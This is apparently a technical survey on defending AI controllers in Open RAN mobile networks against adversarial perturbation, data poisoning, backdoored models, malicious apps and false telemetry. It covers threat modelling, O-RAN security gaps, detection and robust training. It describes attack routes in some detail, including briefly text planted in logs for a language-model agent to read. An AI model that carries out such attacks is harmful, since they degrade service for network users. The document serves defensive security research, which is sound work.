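# Defending AI network controllers against adversarial manipulation

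## AI controllers in networks and what it means to attack them

An AI controller is a learned model whose outputs change how a network runs, without a person approving each decision. Mobile operators and their suppliers are trying out such models to switch cells off when demand is low, move phones from crowded cells to quieter ones, and divide radio capacity between services. An attacker who supplied the model, or who alters its input data, can make it harm the network. Work on defenses ranges from training the model to tolerate false data to taking control away from it while keeping the network running.

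### The control loop

Any network controller repeatedly measures the network, chooses an action and carries it out. Engineers call this cycle a control loop and its measurements (load, throughput, error rate and so on) telemetry. The usual template in telecommunications is MAPE-K, which stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over a shared base of knowledge. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) traces how analysis and planning moved from people to software. For decades, people watched alarms and changed configurations by set procedures. Automation then took over much of the routine work, but engineers still wrote its rules. An AI controller replaces those rules with a model fitted to data, and engineers cannot predict its behaviour in an unforeseen situation by reading the model as they could read a rule.

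Learned models are now used in several kinds of network control loop. Software-defined networking separates the software that chooses paths for traffic from the devices that forward it. That software is logically centralized, so a model there can set routes for many devices at once. Congestion control runs at the edge of the network, where a sending computer measures delay and lost packets and adjusts how fast it transmits. A learned version replaces the hand-written adjustment rule with a neural network.

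In intent-based networking, an operator states a desired outcome, and the management system works out a configuration that should achieve it and keeps checking the result. Language-model agents are starting to translate these outcomes into configurations. In *From Telemetry to Intelligence*, Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that these agents need logs, policies, standards, tool descriptions and records of past decisions as well as numerical data. An attacker could falsify any of these additional inputs.

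### Open RAN and its two controllers

The radio access network (RAN) consists of the antennas, base stations and software that connect phones to a mobile network by radio. Traditionally, one vendor supplied it as a closed system, and the data stayed inside. Open RAN (O-RAN) splits the base station into units from different vendors, joins them through open interfaces, and gives outside applications access to telemetry and some of the controls. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) treats that access as both the design's main attraction and a source of weakness.

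O-RAN has two RAN Intelligent Controllers (RICs), which run control applications. The non-real-time RIC is part of the operator's central management system and hosts applications called rApps. The near-real-time RIC works closer to the base stations and hosts xApps. Researchers have also proposed dApps, which would run inside the base station's processing units. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* that O-RAN specifications do not yet treat dApps as a standard tier. The comparison below follows Mayhoub and colleagues.

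| Application | Where it runs | Loop time | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|
| rApp | Non-real-time RIC | Over 1 second | Network-wide measurements, history, management data |
| xApp | Near-real-time RIC | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Recent telemetry, policies from rApps |
| dApp | Base-station processing units | Under 10 milliseconds | Radio signals, local data |

These loops run at the same time. ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026) requires the slower loop in a given use case to take significantly longer than the faster one, because the combination may otherwise be unstable. The slower application often sets limits for the faster one. *A Unified E2E Energy Efficiency Testing Framework for Open RAN* (2026) describes such a pair from the company Rimedo Labs, in which an rApp with a view of the whole network sends thresholds to an xApp that switches individual cells on and off.

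Applications on a RIC also share a data store. The O-RAN Software Community's *Shared Data Layer (SDL)* documentation describes this layer as a fast interface through which applications can store and share any kind of data, including their own working state. The O-RAN security rules require the platform to authenticate an xApp before it gets access, and roles then limit that access. Gajjar and colleagues warn that a carelessly assigned role can let an application write telemetry when it only needs to read it. That application could then change the data another one acts on, which is one of several routes of attack.

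### A power-saving rApp

Switching off spare cells is a good example because the task is simple and the harm from a mistake is easy to picture. Operators usually cover the same area with several frequency bands. *Mobile Network Control with a World Model* (Bouton, Mitsioni and colleagues, 2026), a study from Ericsson Research, describes the standard arrangement, in which coverage cells stay on at all times, while capacity cells add room at busy hours and may sleep at quiet ones. The base station tracks what share of each cell's physical resource blocks, the units of radio capacity it allocates, is in use. A capacity cell goes to sleep when its share drops below a sleep threshold, and wakes when the load on its coverage cell rises above a wake-up threshold. The base station applies these rules within seconds, while an rApp can reset the thresholds at most once every 15 minutes.

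The rApp that Gajjar and colleagues studied uses a small convolutional network, a type of model best known from image recognition, to decide which cells to switch on or off. Each sector (the area that one set of antennas serves) has one coverage cell and two capacity cells. The model takes in the load on all three and on neighbouring cells, then chooses one of six commands: activate or deactivate the first capacity cell, the second, or both. Its training data came from a city-scale mobile network that recorded load every 15 minutes for 40 days.

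*Towards AI-Native RAN* (2025) describes a large field trial in which China Mobile tested two AI-based schemes that saved 26.6% and 34.16% of energy compared with a network with no energy-saving mechanism. Conventional methods already saved about 21%, so AI added roughly 5 to 13 percentage points. In *ONDT* (2026), a virtual copy of an O-RAN network for testing applications, an rApp saved about 35%, but the share of cases in which users' throughput fell below the required level rose by 3 to 4 percentage points.

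That second figure matters to a defender because it shows that even a healthy controller makes harmful mistakes. Reiss, Catalan-Cid and colleagues (2026) counted these mistakes in *A Practical AI-Driven Strategy for Cell On/Off Switching under Adaptable QoS Constraints*, using a month of data from a European operator on 70 5G cells at 24 sites. Their model uses the last two and a half hours of load to estimate the probability that a 5G cell must stay on for the next 15 minutes. If the estimate falls below a chosen cut-off, the cell goes off. An "outage decision" switches off a cell that users need, and a "missed opportunity" leaves an idle one running. Lowering the cut-off reduces outage decisions but leaves more idle cells running. With a requirement of at least 10 megabits per second for users, the cut-off had to be about 0.2 to keep outage decisions under 5% of the cases where the cell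 should have stayed on.

On data from a later week, the model achieved between 63% and 96% of the savings of an ideal strategy, but it exceeded its outage limit in several settings. Reiss and colleagues attribute this to changing patterns of use and conclude that the model needs periodic retraining. These errors occurred without an attack, so a detector for a controller like this one has to distinguish malicious errors from ordinary errors that change over time.

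### Reinforcement learning

Both of these models learned from examples labelled with the right answer, but many other controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score after each one, and gradually favours the actions that lead to higher total scores. *Deep* reinforcement learning does this with a neural network, and *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) calls it the dominant way of producing xApps' decision rules.

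Applied to cell switching, the terms work out as follows. The state $s_t$ is the condition of the network at step $t$, such as the load on every cell. The action $a_t$ is what the controller does, for instance putting one capacity cell to sleep. The reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the score for that step, perhaps the energy saved minus a penalty for every user whose connection became too slow. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities for the possible actions. The return is the sum of rewards over a whole run, with later ones usually discounted:

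$$G = r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With 15-minute steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty ten steps (two and a half hours) from now counts for about 35% of the same penalty now. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it counts for about 90%. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G]$. An attacker can therefore target the return too, and one large error may lower it less than a series of slightly bad choices, none of which looks odd alone.

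Lu and colleagues stress that, in practice, a controller on a RIC never receives the true state. Its telemetry is sampled, averaged and delayed, so its view is incomplete and it often needs recent history to choose well. Developers train controllers in simulators or on old logs, because trial and error on a live network would disrupt service. *ORAN-DEFEND* adds that training a good policy costs more than individual operators can sustain, which is driving a growing market in pretrained policies from vendors and public repositories. Operators therefore run policies that others trained, on data the operators may never have inspected.

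### How a wrong decision feeds back

When an AI controller makes an error, it changes the network that supplies its next input. Bouton and colleagues express this dependence as $x_{t+1} = h(x_t, u_t)$, where the next set of measurements $x_{t+1}$ depends on the current measurements $x_t$ and on the configuration change $u_t$ that the controller has just made. Much of the research on fooling learned models developed around image classifiers, which are a misleading comparison in this respect because mislabeling a photograph does not change that photograph or the next one.

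Suppose false load readings lead the rApp to put a busy capacity cell to sleep at six in the evening. Its users move to the coverage cell, whose load climbs, while the sleeping cell correctly reports zero load. Fifteen minutes later, the model receives accurate readings from a network that the attack has changed, so the harm may continue even if the attacker has stopped. The zero is also ambiguous, because a cell that nobody needs reports the same load as one that has just turned its users away. Evidence of the mistake is now at the coverage cell and in the speeds that users get.

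Feedback can also help the defender, because the rising load on the coverage cell triggers the base station's wake-up rule. The rApp in *ONDT* switches a cell off based on load but back on based on users' actual throughput, so it could still switch the cell back on if an attacker falsified only the load figures.

Without such a correction, the damage is considerable. Gajjar and colleagues ran their attack in a commercial network emulator, where it turned off two of six capacity cells at peak hours. The displaced users all moved to the coverage cell, and throughput dropped sharply. The model was an ordinary classifier with no reinforcement learning, so its errors were harmful because of its place in the control loop. A fast wake-up rule in a real base station might have ended the episode sooner, depending on its thresholds.

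Other controllers can spread the disturbance further. In the example, a traffic-steering xApp could react to the congestion by pushing users into neighbouring sectors. Belter and Głąbowski describe networks in which separately built functions for throughput, energy and cloud resources all act on the same infrastructure. In these networks, each function's actions are sensible by its own measure but sometimes harm the network as a whole.

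### Perturbation, poisoning and backdoors

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen to make the model decide wrongly. The attacker makes the change while the controller is running and does not alter the model itself. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this in a network that several operators share. One cell misreported its own performance figures, and a traffic-steering xApp sent it more than its fair share of users. When Gajjar and colleagues attacked the power-saving rApp with full knowledge of its model, they obtained the command they wanted in about 9% of attempts at the tightest limit on the size of the change, and in about 79% when the limit was ten times looser.

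Poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns. An attacker who falsified one district's stored load records for long enough could teach the rApp that the district's evening peak is a quiet period. The rApp would then make wrong decisions even with accurate run-time telemetry, until the operator retrained it on clean data. Periodic retraining, which Reiss and colleagues recommend for good reasons, also gives an attacker repeated chances to poison the model.

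A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model and set off by a particular input pattern, called the trigger. For example, a power-saving rApp with a backdoor could save energy as advertised for months, then shut down every capacity cell it can control when an unusual combination of loads appears on three particular cells. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, as can a dishonest supplier who controls the training. Ordinary acceptance tests will probably miss the backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger. Gajjar and colleagues cite a US government review of Open RAN security that acknowledges operators often cannot detect backdoors when they install an application.

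### Proactive and dynamic defence

A proactive defence is one that the operator puts in place before seeing any attack. A dynamic defence changes during operation, either on a schedule or in response to evidence. A defence can be both proactive and dynamic.

Before the power-saving rApp goes live, its developers can train it on both true and falsified load readings, so that small changes no longer flip its output. The operator can search a purchased model for triggers. These defenses are proactive and remain fixed once the model is in service.

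During operation, the operator can compare each cell's reports with values expected from its neighbours' figures. Aizikovich and colleagues built such a monitor using a neural network that learns the normal pattern of reports across the network. The defence becomes dynamic when an alarm triggers a change, such as handing switching back to a fallback controller that uses fixed thresholds. On China Mobile's figures, this would give up the 5 to 13 points of extra saving but keep the rest. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) also works after training, using Monte-Carlo planning, a search through simulated futures, to counter backdoors in reinforcement-learned policies.

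Random variation is both proactive and dynamic. The operator might wake a sleeping cell at unpredictable times to see whether users return to it, or switch between separately trained models on a secret schedule. The operator does not have to detect an attack first, and a controller that keeps changing is harder for an attacker to prepare for. The drawbacks are some wasted energy and the work of maintaining several models.

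A controller's loop time limits how much checking it can do. The power-saving rApp has up to 15 minutes between decisions, enough for cross-checks and even for a person to look at an alarm. An xApp has at most one second. Attackers must meet the same deadline. Gajjar and colleagues tried to use an imitation of an xApp's model to compute a new perturbation for each input to the xApp, which recognises radio interference. When the imitation used the DenseNet121 architecture, the computation was so slow that the attack missed 87.5% of the inputs.

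## Working out what an attacker can reach

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they can reach and what they want. For an AI controller, it has to cover data and suppliers as well as software, because an attacker who never touches the code can still choose the controller's inputs or training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) adapts a risk-assessment method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to O-RAN. It lists the assets first, then the possible attackers with their capabilities and goals, and finally the attacks.

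### Drawing up the model

The first step is to list everything that shapes the controller's decisions. Habler and colleagues divide the machine-learning workflow into parts that help build this list: a store of raw measurements, a store of processed inputs, the computer that trains the model, a catalogue of finished models, and the computer that runs the chosen model. For the power-saving rApp, the list would include the load readings from each cell and its neighbours, the 40 days of records used for training, the model file, the software libraries, and every company that supplied any of these. Live readings and stored records need separate entries because an attacker may be able to alter only one of them.

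Beside each entry, the operator lists the accounts, applications and companies that can change it, along with anything that can influence it indirectly. A phone, for example, has no access to the table of cell loads, but its traffic changes the load that the base station measures and reports.

The next task is to describe the attacker's knowledge, budget, timing and aim. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G*, Sanon, Sant and Schotten call full knowledge of the model (a white-box attack) the most severe case and the least practical. A black-box attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Keeping the model secret offers weak protection, because an application that can observe those inputs and outputs can train an imitation of the model, as Gajjar and colleagues did.

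Researchers usually express the budget as a limit on the size of the change. If $x$ is the true input, $\delta$ the attacker's change, $f$ the model and $y_{\text{adv}}$ the decision that the attacker wants, the attacker looks for a $\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta) = y_{\text{adv}}, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

The bars stand for a measure of size. If that measure is the largest change to any single reading, and loads run from 0 to 1, then $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lets an attacker report a true load of 60% as anything from 50% to 70%. In a network, which readings the attacker can change often matters more than the size of the change. An attacker who controls one cell may be able to report any plausible load for it but not alter its neighbours' figures. The threat model should therefore record both which readings the attacker can change and by how much.

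Timing covers when the attacker acts (before training, before purchase or during operation) and how often. Gajjar and colleagues expect an attacker would have to keep feeding an xApp false input because it makes new decisions so often.

Some attackers want to cause any wrong decision, while others want to cause a particular one. They may also want information. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues, 2024) describes how a malicious xApp could work out whether a certain user's data was in the training set, or copy the operator's model. Neither attack changes the network at the time, but a copied model makes later attacks easier to plan.

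### Routes into the control loop

Dayaratne and colleagues consider a malicious application on the RIC the most plausible route because it costs little compared with fake base-station units or jammers. They assume that the application can read and write the shared data layer, and cite a study by the O-RAN Alliance's security group that mentioned databases without authentication or authorization. Tighter permissions would not always help, because some applications need write access to do their jobs. Gajjar and colleagues describe an rApp that collects and aggregates performance figures for other applications, and could subtly distort those figures without exceeding its role. A malicious application could also flood the platform's message router or send out false routing tables, which would leave a controller without the data it needs.

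An attacker who works by sending radio signals does not need an account on the RIC. Aizikovich and colleagues recount that Habler's team showed a phone could mislead both anomaly detection and predictions of service quality by sending manipulated signals. Encryption does not prevent this, because the base station accurately reports a signal that the attacker did transmit. Gajjar and colleagues describe another experiment, in which an authorized subscriber to the network's analytics passed them to a jammer. By timing its transmissions, the jammer came close to the effect of continuous jamming with much less energy. The threat model should therefore include read access as well.

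An attacker can falsify data on its way to the controller or at its source. Someone who controls an unprotected link could alter the reports it carries. The non-real-time RIC can also take in data from outside the network, so a dishonest or compromised provider could feed false information to an rApp. A base station that sends false reports about itself is harder to deal with, because those reports arrive over a properly secured link.

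Poisoned training data and backdoors can also arrive through a trusted vendor. If an attacker breaks into the vendor's systems and changes the training data, the vendor may deliver a compromised model without knowing it.

An intent-based system also accepts requests, such as one to minimize energy use in one district tonight. A request in valid form could still come from a stolen account, or from text that an attacker has placed in a log that a language-model agent reads. The operator needs to know who can submit requests, whose text the agent reads and how much of the network a single request can change. These questions may soon arise for rApps, since the O-RAN Alliance's *60 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2025* includes a study of intent-driven management for the platform that hosts them.

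### A dishonest cell in a shared network

In *Rogue Cell*, Aizikovich and colleagues examined in detail the case of a base station that reports false data. In their scenario, several operators run cells in one network, and a customer's home operator pays whichever operator serves that customer, so an operator can make money by drawing phones to its own cells.

Four xApps share the steering work in this network. One writes reports from cells and phones to a database, and another looks for phones with unusually poor service. For each of those phones, a prediction xApp forecasts the quality neighbouring cells would provide. The steering xApp then decides whether to move the phone. The dishonest operator knows this process and can change only its own cell's reports. The operator trains a substitute for the prediction model and uses it to find small changes to the reports that make the cell look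 better than it is.

The test network connected a simulator with six cells and 50 moving devices to the O-RAN Software Community's near-real-time RIC. The dishonest cell served 10.61 devices on average, up from 4.27 when it reported honestly. This is an increase of about 148%. The paper calls it a 248.5% greater allocation, but that figure is the ratio of the two averages. One neighbour's average fell from 14.34 devices to 8.21, and to 7.23, about half, in a second scenario with two dishonest cells. These results are device counts and do not measure the service those devices received.

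The proposed detector, MARRS, checks whether a cell's reports fit both its own past behaviour and the state of the rest of the network. It uses autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress data and then rebuild it. Detection works as follows:

1. An autoencoder for each cell compresses a short window of 11 measurements, including throughput, signal strength and the number of devices arriving and leaving.
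2. MARRS joins the compressed version to the average of the other cells' compressed versions.
3. Another autoencoder tries to rebuild the cell's original measurements from this combination.
4. If the error in the rebuilt measurements reaches a threshold, MARRS labels the cell's report untrusted.

The autoencoders trained only on 10,531 records of normal operation. In the test, MARRS caught every malicious window, and 95.8% of its alarms were correct. A plain autoencoder also caught every attack, but only 79.3% of its alarms were correct. The MARRS results, including its reported accuracy of 99.2%, imply that it flagged about 1% of normal windows and that about 18% of the test windows were malicious. Attacks on a live network would presumably be much rarer, so at the same 1% rate, most alarms would be false. Requiring several suspicious windows before an alarm removed all false alarms in the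 test, but some attacks then went undetected.

Aizikovich and colleagues chose the threshold that best balanced missed attacks against false alarms, which requires labelled attacks that an operator may not have. They also did not test an adaptive attacker, one who knows about MARRS and shapes the reports to keep the error low. The attack does not depend on network sharing, since an intruder who compromised a cell through its supply chain could do the same in a network with a single operator.

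### What O-RAN's access controls leave open

O-RAN checks an application mainly at onboarding, when it is admitted to the RIC. Gajjar and colleagues describe the sequence for an xApp. The vendor submits the application with its identity and credentials, and the platform checks cryptographically that nobody has altered the package. The xApp receives a certificate signed by the operator. After that, the xApp and the platform prove their identities to each other when they connect. The xApp's access to data can depend on its role and on attributes such as its function. Similar rules apply to rApps.

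The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body behind the specifications, has kept this approach. In its 2026 security update, the Alliance summarizes the requirements in version 14.0 of its security specification, which its security working group, WG11, issued in February 2026. Vendors must sign applications and supply a list of software components with every delivery. The management platform must validate the signatures, and access to programming interfaces must follow least privilege, so an application gets only the permissions it needs.

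These controls stop an unknown program from joining the RIC and make it hard to alter data in transit, but they do not establish that the data is true. The dishonest cell in the *Rogue Cell* scenario is a legitimate member of the network, so it could hold a valid certificate and send its false reports over an encrypted link. Likewise, a signature shows that a package is the one its vendor signed, but it does not reveal a backdoor that was already in the vendor's model.

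The largest gap comes after onboarding. Gajjar and colleagues found that most RIC implementations do not monitor how running applications behave, so a malicious one could wait until after acceptance to act. The WG11 summary for 2026 includes a category called continuous security monitoring, but its mandatory items are alarms for abnormal use of computing resources, counters for authentication attacks, and counters and alarms for denial-of-service attacks. An rApp with valid credentials that wrote slightly wrong load figures every 15 minutes would probably trigger none of them.

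WG11's mandatory list also names model integrity, prevention of data poisoning, adversarial training and the use of several models together. Most of these measures concern how developers build and protect a model, and nothing on the list requires checking the model's decisions in service. The O-RAN Alliance's 2025 document list mentions a study of which security data to collect, but the study's recommendations were still placeholders for later requirements. In 2026, WG11 was working on continuous monitoring and secure AI, which it describes as groundwork for 6G.

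Some newer work concerns testing products before use. The O-RAN Alliance's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) lists a new onboarding specification and a security assurance scheme for radio units. WG11's plan for 2026 also includes assurance specifications for the distributed unit, which is part of the base station, and for the management platform that includes the non-real-time RIC, but not for the near-real-time RIC.

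Katsis, Karim and Bertino (2025), in *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks*, see further gaps in how operators buy applications and define what each one may do. The power-saving rApp, for example, needs permission to switch capacity cells within its area but not to change traffic-steering policies. Katsis and colleagues also fault an earlier survey for leaving out ways to verify an opaque model, including reproducible builds, benchmark datasets and records of training.

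*Toward a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* proposes to keep checking an application's code while it runs. The platform challenges the application, called an xApp, to return a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its code. This could reveal changes made after onboarding, but not malicious behaviour already in the approved version, because the hash would still be correct.

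Operators should also check which edition of the requirements they are using. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) reproduces version 9.1, while WG11 had reached version 14.0 by February 2026. ETSI's companion document, *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), reproduces version 3.0, compared with WG11's version 8.0.

### Ranking the routes

After listing the possible attack routes, the operator has to decide which to deal with first. Sanon and colleagues use a formula from earlier work by Raff and colleagues, in which risk exposure is the probability of an attack multiplied by the loss it would cause. In their example, a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are hostile. If every hostile input succeeds, overall accuracy is $0.99 \times 0.95 = 94.05\%$, so a hardened replacement must be at least that accurate to be worthwhile.

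This calculation assumes all errors are equally harmful, which is unlikely for a network controller because an attacker can wait for the busiest hour. If an error on a hostile input did ten times as much harm as an error on an ordinary input, and the hardened model were equally accurate on both kinds of input, it would break even at about 86% accuracy.

The probability is much harder to estimate. Sanon and colleagues note that few learned models are in operational use in mobile networks and that real-world data is scarce. Gajjar and colleagues cite several breaches at commercial operators, but these were ordinary intrusions or configuration errors, and none involved misleading an AI controller. A 4G misconfiguration affecting Virgin Media O2 exposed device locations, intruders at NTT Com reached information from nearly 18,000 organizations, and malware at SK Telecom led to a leak of 26.96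 million records. Neither Gajjar and colleagues nor Aizikovich and colleagues document an attack that misled an AI controller on a commercial network, and their demonstrations used simulators, emulators and a laboratory testbed.

The breaches still matter for the threat model because they show that outsiders get into operators' systems by simple means. Sanon and colleagues classify attacks as realistic, solvable, impractical or unrealistic, and the last class is for attacks that would succeed only through negligence. That label could mislead a telecoms operator, because basic flaws such as default passwords cause a large proportion of the sector's breaches, according to a statement by the chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that Gajjar and colleagues cite.

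With so little evidence on probability, it makes sense to rank mainly by harm. For the power-saving rApp, a rough measure is the number of capacity cells wrongly switched off multiplied by the hours they stay off at busy times. Imagine an rApp that controls 400 capacity cells:

- False reports that close two cells for three hours cost 6 cell-hours.
- A backdoor that closes all 400 cells for an hour costs 400.
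- Poisoned records that make the rApp close 20 cells for two hours every evening cost 1,200 over 30 days, if nobody notices.

The table puts the backdoor first because the total understates its harm. Losing every capacity cell at once leaves no spare capacity nearby. The order of the other routes depends on the network, especially on how many cells one account or request can affect.

| Route | Access needed | Effect on the power-saving rApp | First control to apply |
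|---|---|---|---|
| Model bought with a backdoor | Control of the vendor's training process or model file | Shuts down every capacity cell it manages when the trigger appears | A limit, enforced outside the model, on how many cells may sleep at once |
| Poisoned training data | Write access to stored load records before training | Treats certain busy periods as quiet until the operator retrains it on clean data | Write-protected records, with a comparison of old and new models before each update |
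| Another application writing to shared telemetry | An admitted application with write permission | Sees low load on busy cells and puts them to sleep | Read-only access for every application that does not need to write |
| Malicious request to an intent-based system | An account that can submit requests, or control of text that the system reads | Receives thresholds that favour energy saving over service across a whole district | Limits on what one request can change, with human approval for large changes |
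| Compromised data feed | Control of a cell, a data provider or an unprotected link | Switches cells wrongly in the sectors that the feed describes | Authenticated links, plus a comparison with neighbouring cells' load |
| False signals over the radio | A transmitter or a group of phones near the cell | Keeps idle cells awake because of artificial traffic, or closes a cell after jamming has driven its users away | A local wake-up rule based on load at the coverage cell |

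The limit on sleeping cells also reduces the harm from most of the other routes, because it caps the damage even when the attack goes unrecognized. It would have to run where the rApp's supplier cannot change it. It must also apply to each sector, not just the whole network, because an attacker could otherwise stay within the total while putting every capacity cell in one busy district to sleep.

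## Hardening the controller before deployment

Hardening aims to prevent wrong decisions, either by training the model differently or by proving properties of it before deployment. A limit on sleeping cells, by contrast, caps the damage from a wrong decision. Some hardening methods only make attacks harder in tests, while others give a mathematical guarantee for input changes up to a stated size. Two studies of the same kind of O-RAN application, from 2024 and 2025, reached opposite conclusions about which method works best.

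### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack the model while it is learning and train it to give the right answer anyway. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats this as a min-max problem, in which one side of the calculation makes the error as large as possible and the other makes that worst error as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

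Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the model $f$, $x$ is a training input, and $y$ is the right answer for $x$. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's output is. As in the threat model, $\delta$ is the attacker's change and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on its size.

For the power-saving rApp, one round of training would go like this:

1. Take a past record of cell loads and the correct switching command.
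2. Search the allowed range for the false loads that increase the loss most. The usual search, projected gradient descent, changes the loads in small steps and pulls back any that leave the range.
3. Adjust the model so that it does better on those false loads.
4. Repeat with a new search, because the worst false loads for the old model may not be the worst for the new one.

Danskin's theorem justifies the third step. If the search has found the true worst case, an adjustment that reduces the loss there also reduces the worst-case loss. In practice the search may miss the worst case, so adversarial training gives no guarantee, and a better search could still find false loads that fool the finished model.

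The choice of $\varepsilon$ also affects normal performance. A cell may be safe to switch off at 50% load but not at 60%. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, training pushes the model to give the right command for a true load of 60% even when the reading is 50%. A cell whose true load is 50% produces the same reading, so the model cannot give the right command in both cases from that reading alone. It will probably keep more cells on and save less energy.

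### Penalising changed actions

Early defences for reinforcement learning borrowed from image classification, even though reinforcement learning has no list of right answers to train against and each action affects what the controller observes next. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes one by Behzadan and Munir, who periodically added falsified observations to the stored experience from which a controller learned.

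*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) found that training a controller under attack often fails. In a test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an ordinary controller earned a reward of 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest attack. A controller trained with attacks on half of its steps did far worse, earning 174 without an attack and 42 under one. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that this happens because the effects of false observations build up over a run, so an attack of fixed strength tends to be either too destructive to learn from or too mild to be useful.

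Zhang and colleagues instead penalise a policy if its action changes when its observation shifts by up to a set distance. In their model, the attacker can replace the controller's observation of the true state $s$ with any $\hat s$ from a permitted set $B(s)$. The controller acts on $\hat s$, but the environment continues from $s$. For the power-saving rApp, $B(s)$ could contain every combination of cell loads in which one cell's load is wrong by up to 10 percentage points.

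Many controllers choose from a fixed list of actions by estimating the return from each one, written $Q_\theta(s,a)$, and taking the highest. If $a^*(s)$ is the action the controller would take on the true observation, the penalty is

$$P(\theta)=\sum_s \max\left\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\max_{a\neq a^*(s)}\big[Q_\theta(\hat s,a)-Q_\theta(\hat s,a^*(s))\big],\;-c\right\}$$

The term in square brackets measures how far a rival action's value exceeds the original action's value on a false observation. Once the original action's value exceeds every rival's by at least $c$ throughout $B(s)$, the penalty reaches its minimum and stops influencing training. Developers multiply $P(\theta)$ by a weight that sets how much robustness matters, then add the result to the ordinary training loss. For a controller that outputs a number, such as a sleep threshold or a sending rate, the penalty grows with the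 squared distance between the outputs for the true and false observations.

A theorem in the same paper connects changed actions to lost return:

$$\max_s\big[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big]\;\le\; 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] r_{\max}\;\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

$V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ without an attack, $\tilde V(s)$ is the return under the worst attack, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward possible in one step. $D$ is the total variation distance between two sets of action probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no action is possible under both.

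The theorem explains why the penalty should help, but the bound is too loose to serve as a service guarantee. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. The return cannot exceed 10, but the bound multiplies $D$ by 182, so it rules nothing out unless $D$ stays below about 0.055 in every state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $D$ would have to stay below about 0.005.

In tests, the penalty worked much better than the bound suggests. The best penalised Hopper controller earned a reward of 1,403 under the strongest attack, nearly twice as much as the ordinary controller, and also did slightly better than the ordinary controller when there was no attack. On Humanoid, a more complex simulated robot, the penalty raised reward under attack from 884 to 6,074 and also raised reward without an attack. In the Atari game Pong, an attack cut an ordinary controller's score from the best possible to the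 worst, while a penalised controller kept its perfect score.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under the strongest attack, there may be no single policy that is best in every state, because better protection in one state sometimes means worse protection in another. An operator may therefore have to decide which situations matter most, such as busy hours in a crowded district. The researchers also found cases where a policy that chooses partly at random does better than any fixed rule.

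### Stronger attackers during training

The penalty applies to each observation separately, but an attacker can plan over a whole run. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) therefore trains a second model as the attacker. The attacker learns to minimise the controller's return, then the controller learns to withstand that attacker, and the two alternate. *Reward-Preserving Attacks* adjusts the attack's strength in each state so that the controller can still achieve its worst-case return plus a chosen share of the gap between that and its normal return. Training against these attacks at moderate settings produced policies that resisted attacks of many strengths and kept their normal performance.

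*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) compared six methods on simulated robots. It tested each controller against 2,328 trained attackers because settings that make an attacker strong against one defence often fail against another. The table gives rewards for two of the robots, and the "worst" columns show the lowest reward across all attacks. Training times are for HalfCheetah, relative to ordinary training.

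| Method | HalfCheetah, normal | HalfCheetah, worst | Hopper, normal | Hopper, worst | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on changed actions, from Zhang and colleagues | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 1.9 times |
| Radial: minimises an upper bound on the loss under attack | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 | 2.0 times |
| SA-ATLA: trains against an attacker that chooses false observations | 5,401 | 343 | 3,261 | 869 | 2.1 times |
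| PA-ATLA: trains against an attacker that chooses bad actions to induce | 4,294 | 1,934 | 3,106 | 615 | 3.9 times |
| WocaR-RL: trains an extra network to estimate worst-case return | 5,666 | −89 | 3,317 | 596 | 2.1 times |
| Advis: estimates return under attack from ordinary runs | 4,781 | 4,111 | 2,600 | 1,569 | 1.4 times |

On HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL had the best normal reward but the worst result under attack, so good normal performance is no evidence of robustness. On Hopper, Advis had the best worst-case result, but its normal reward was about 27% lower than the penalised controller's.

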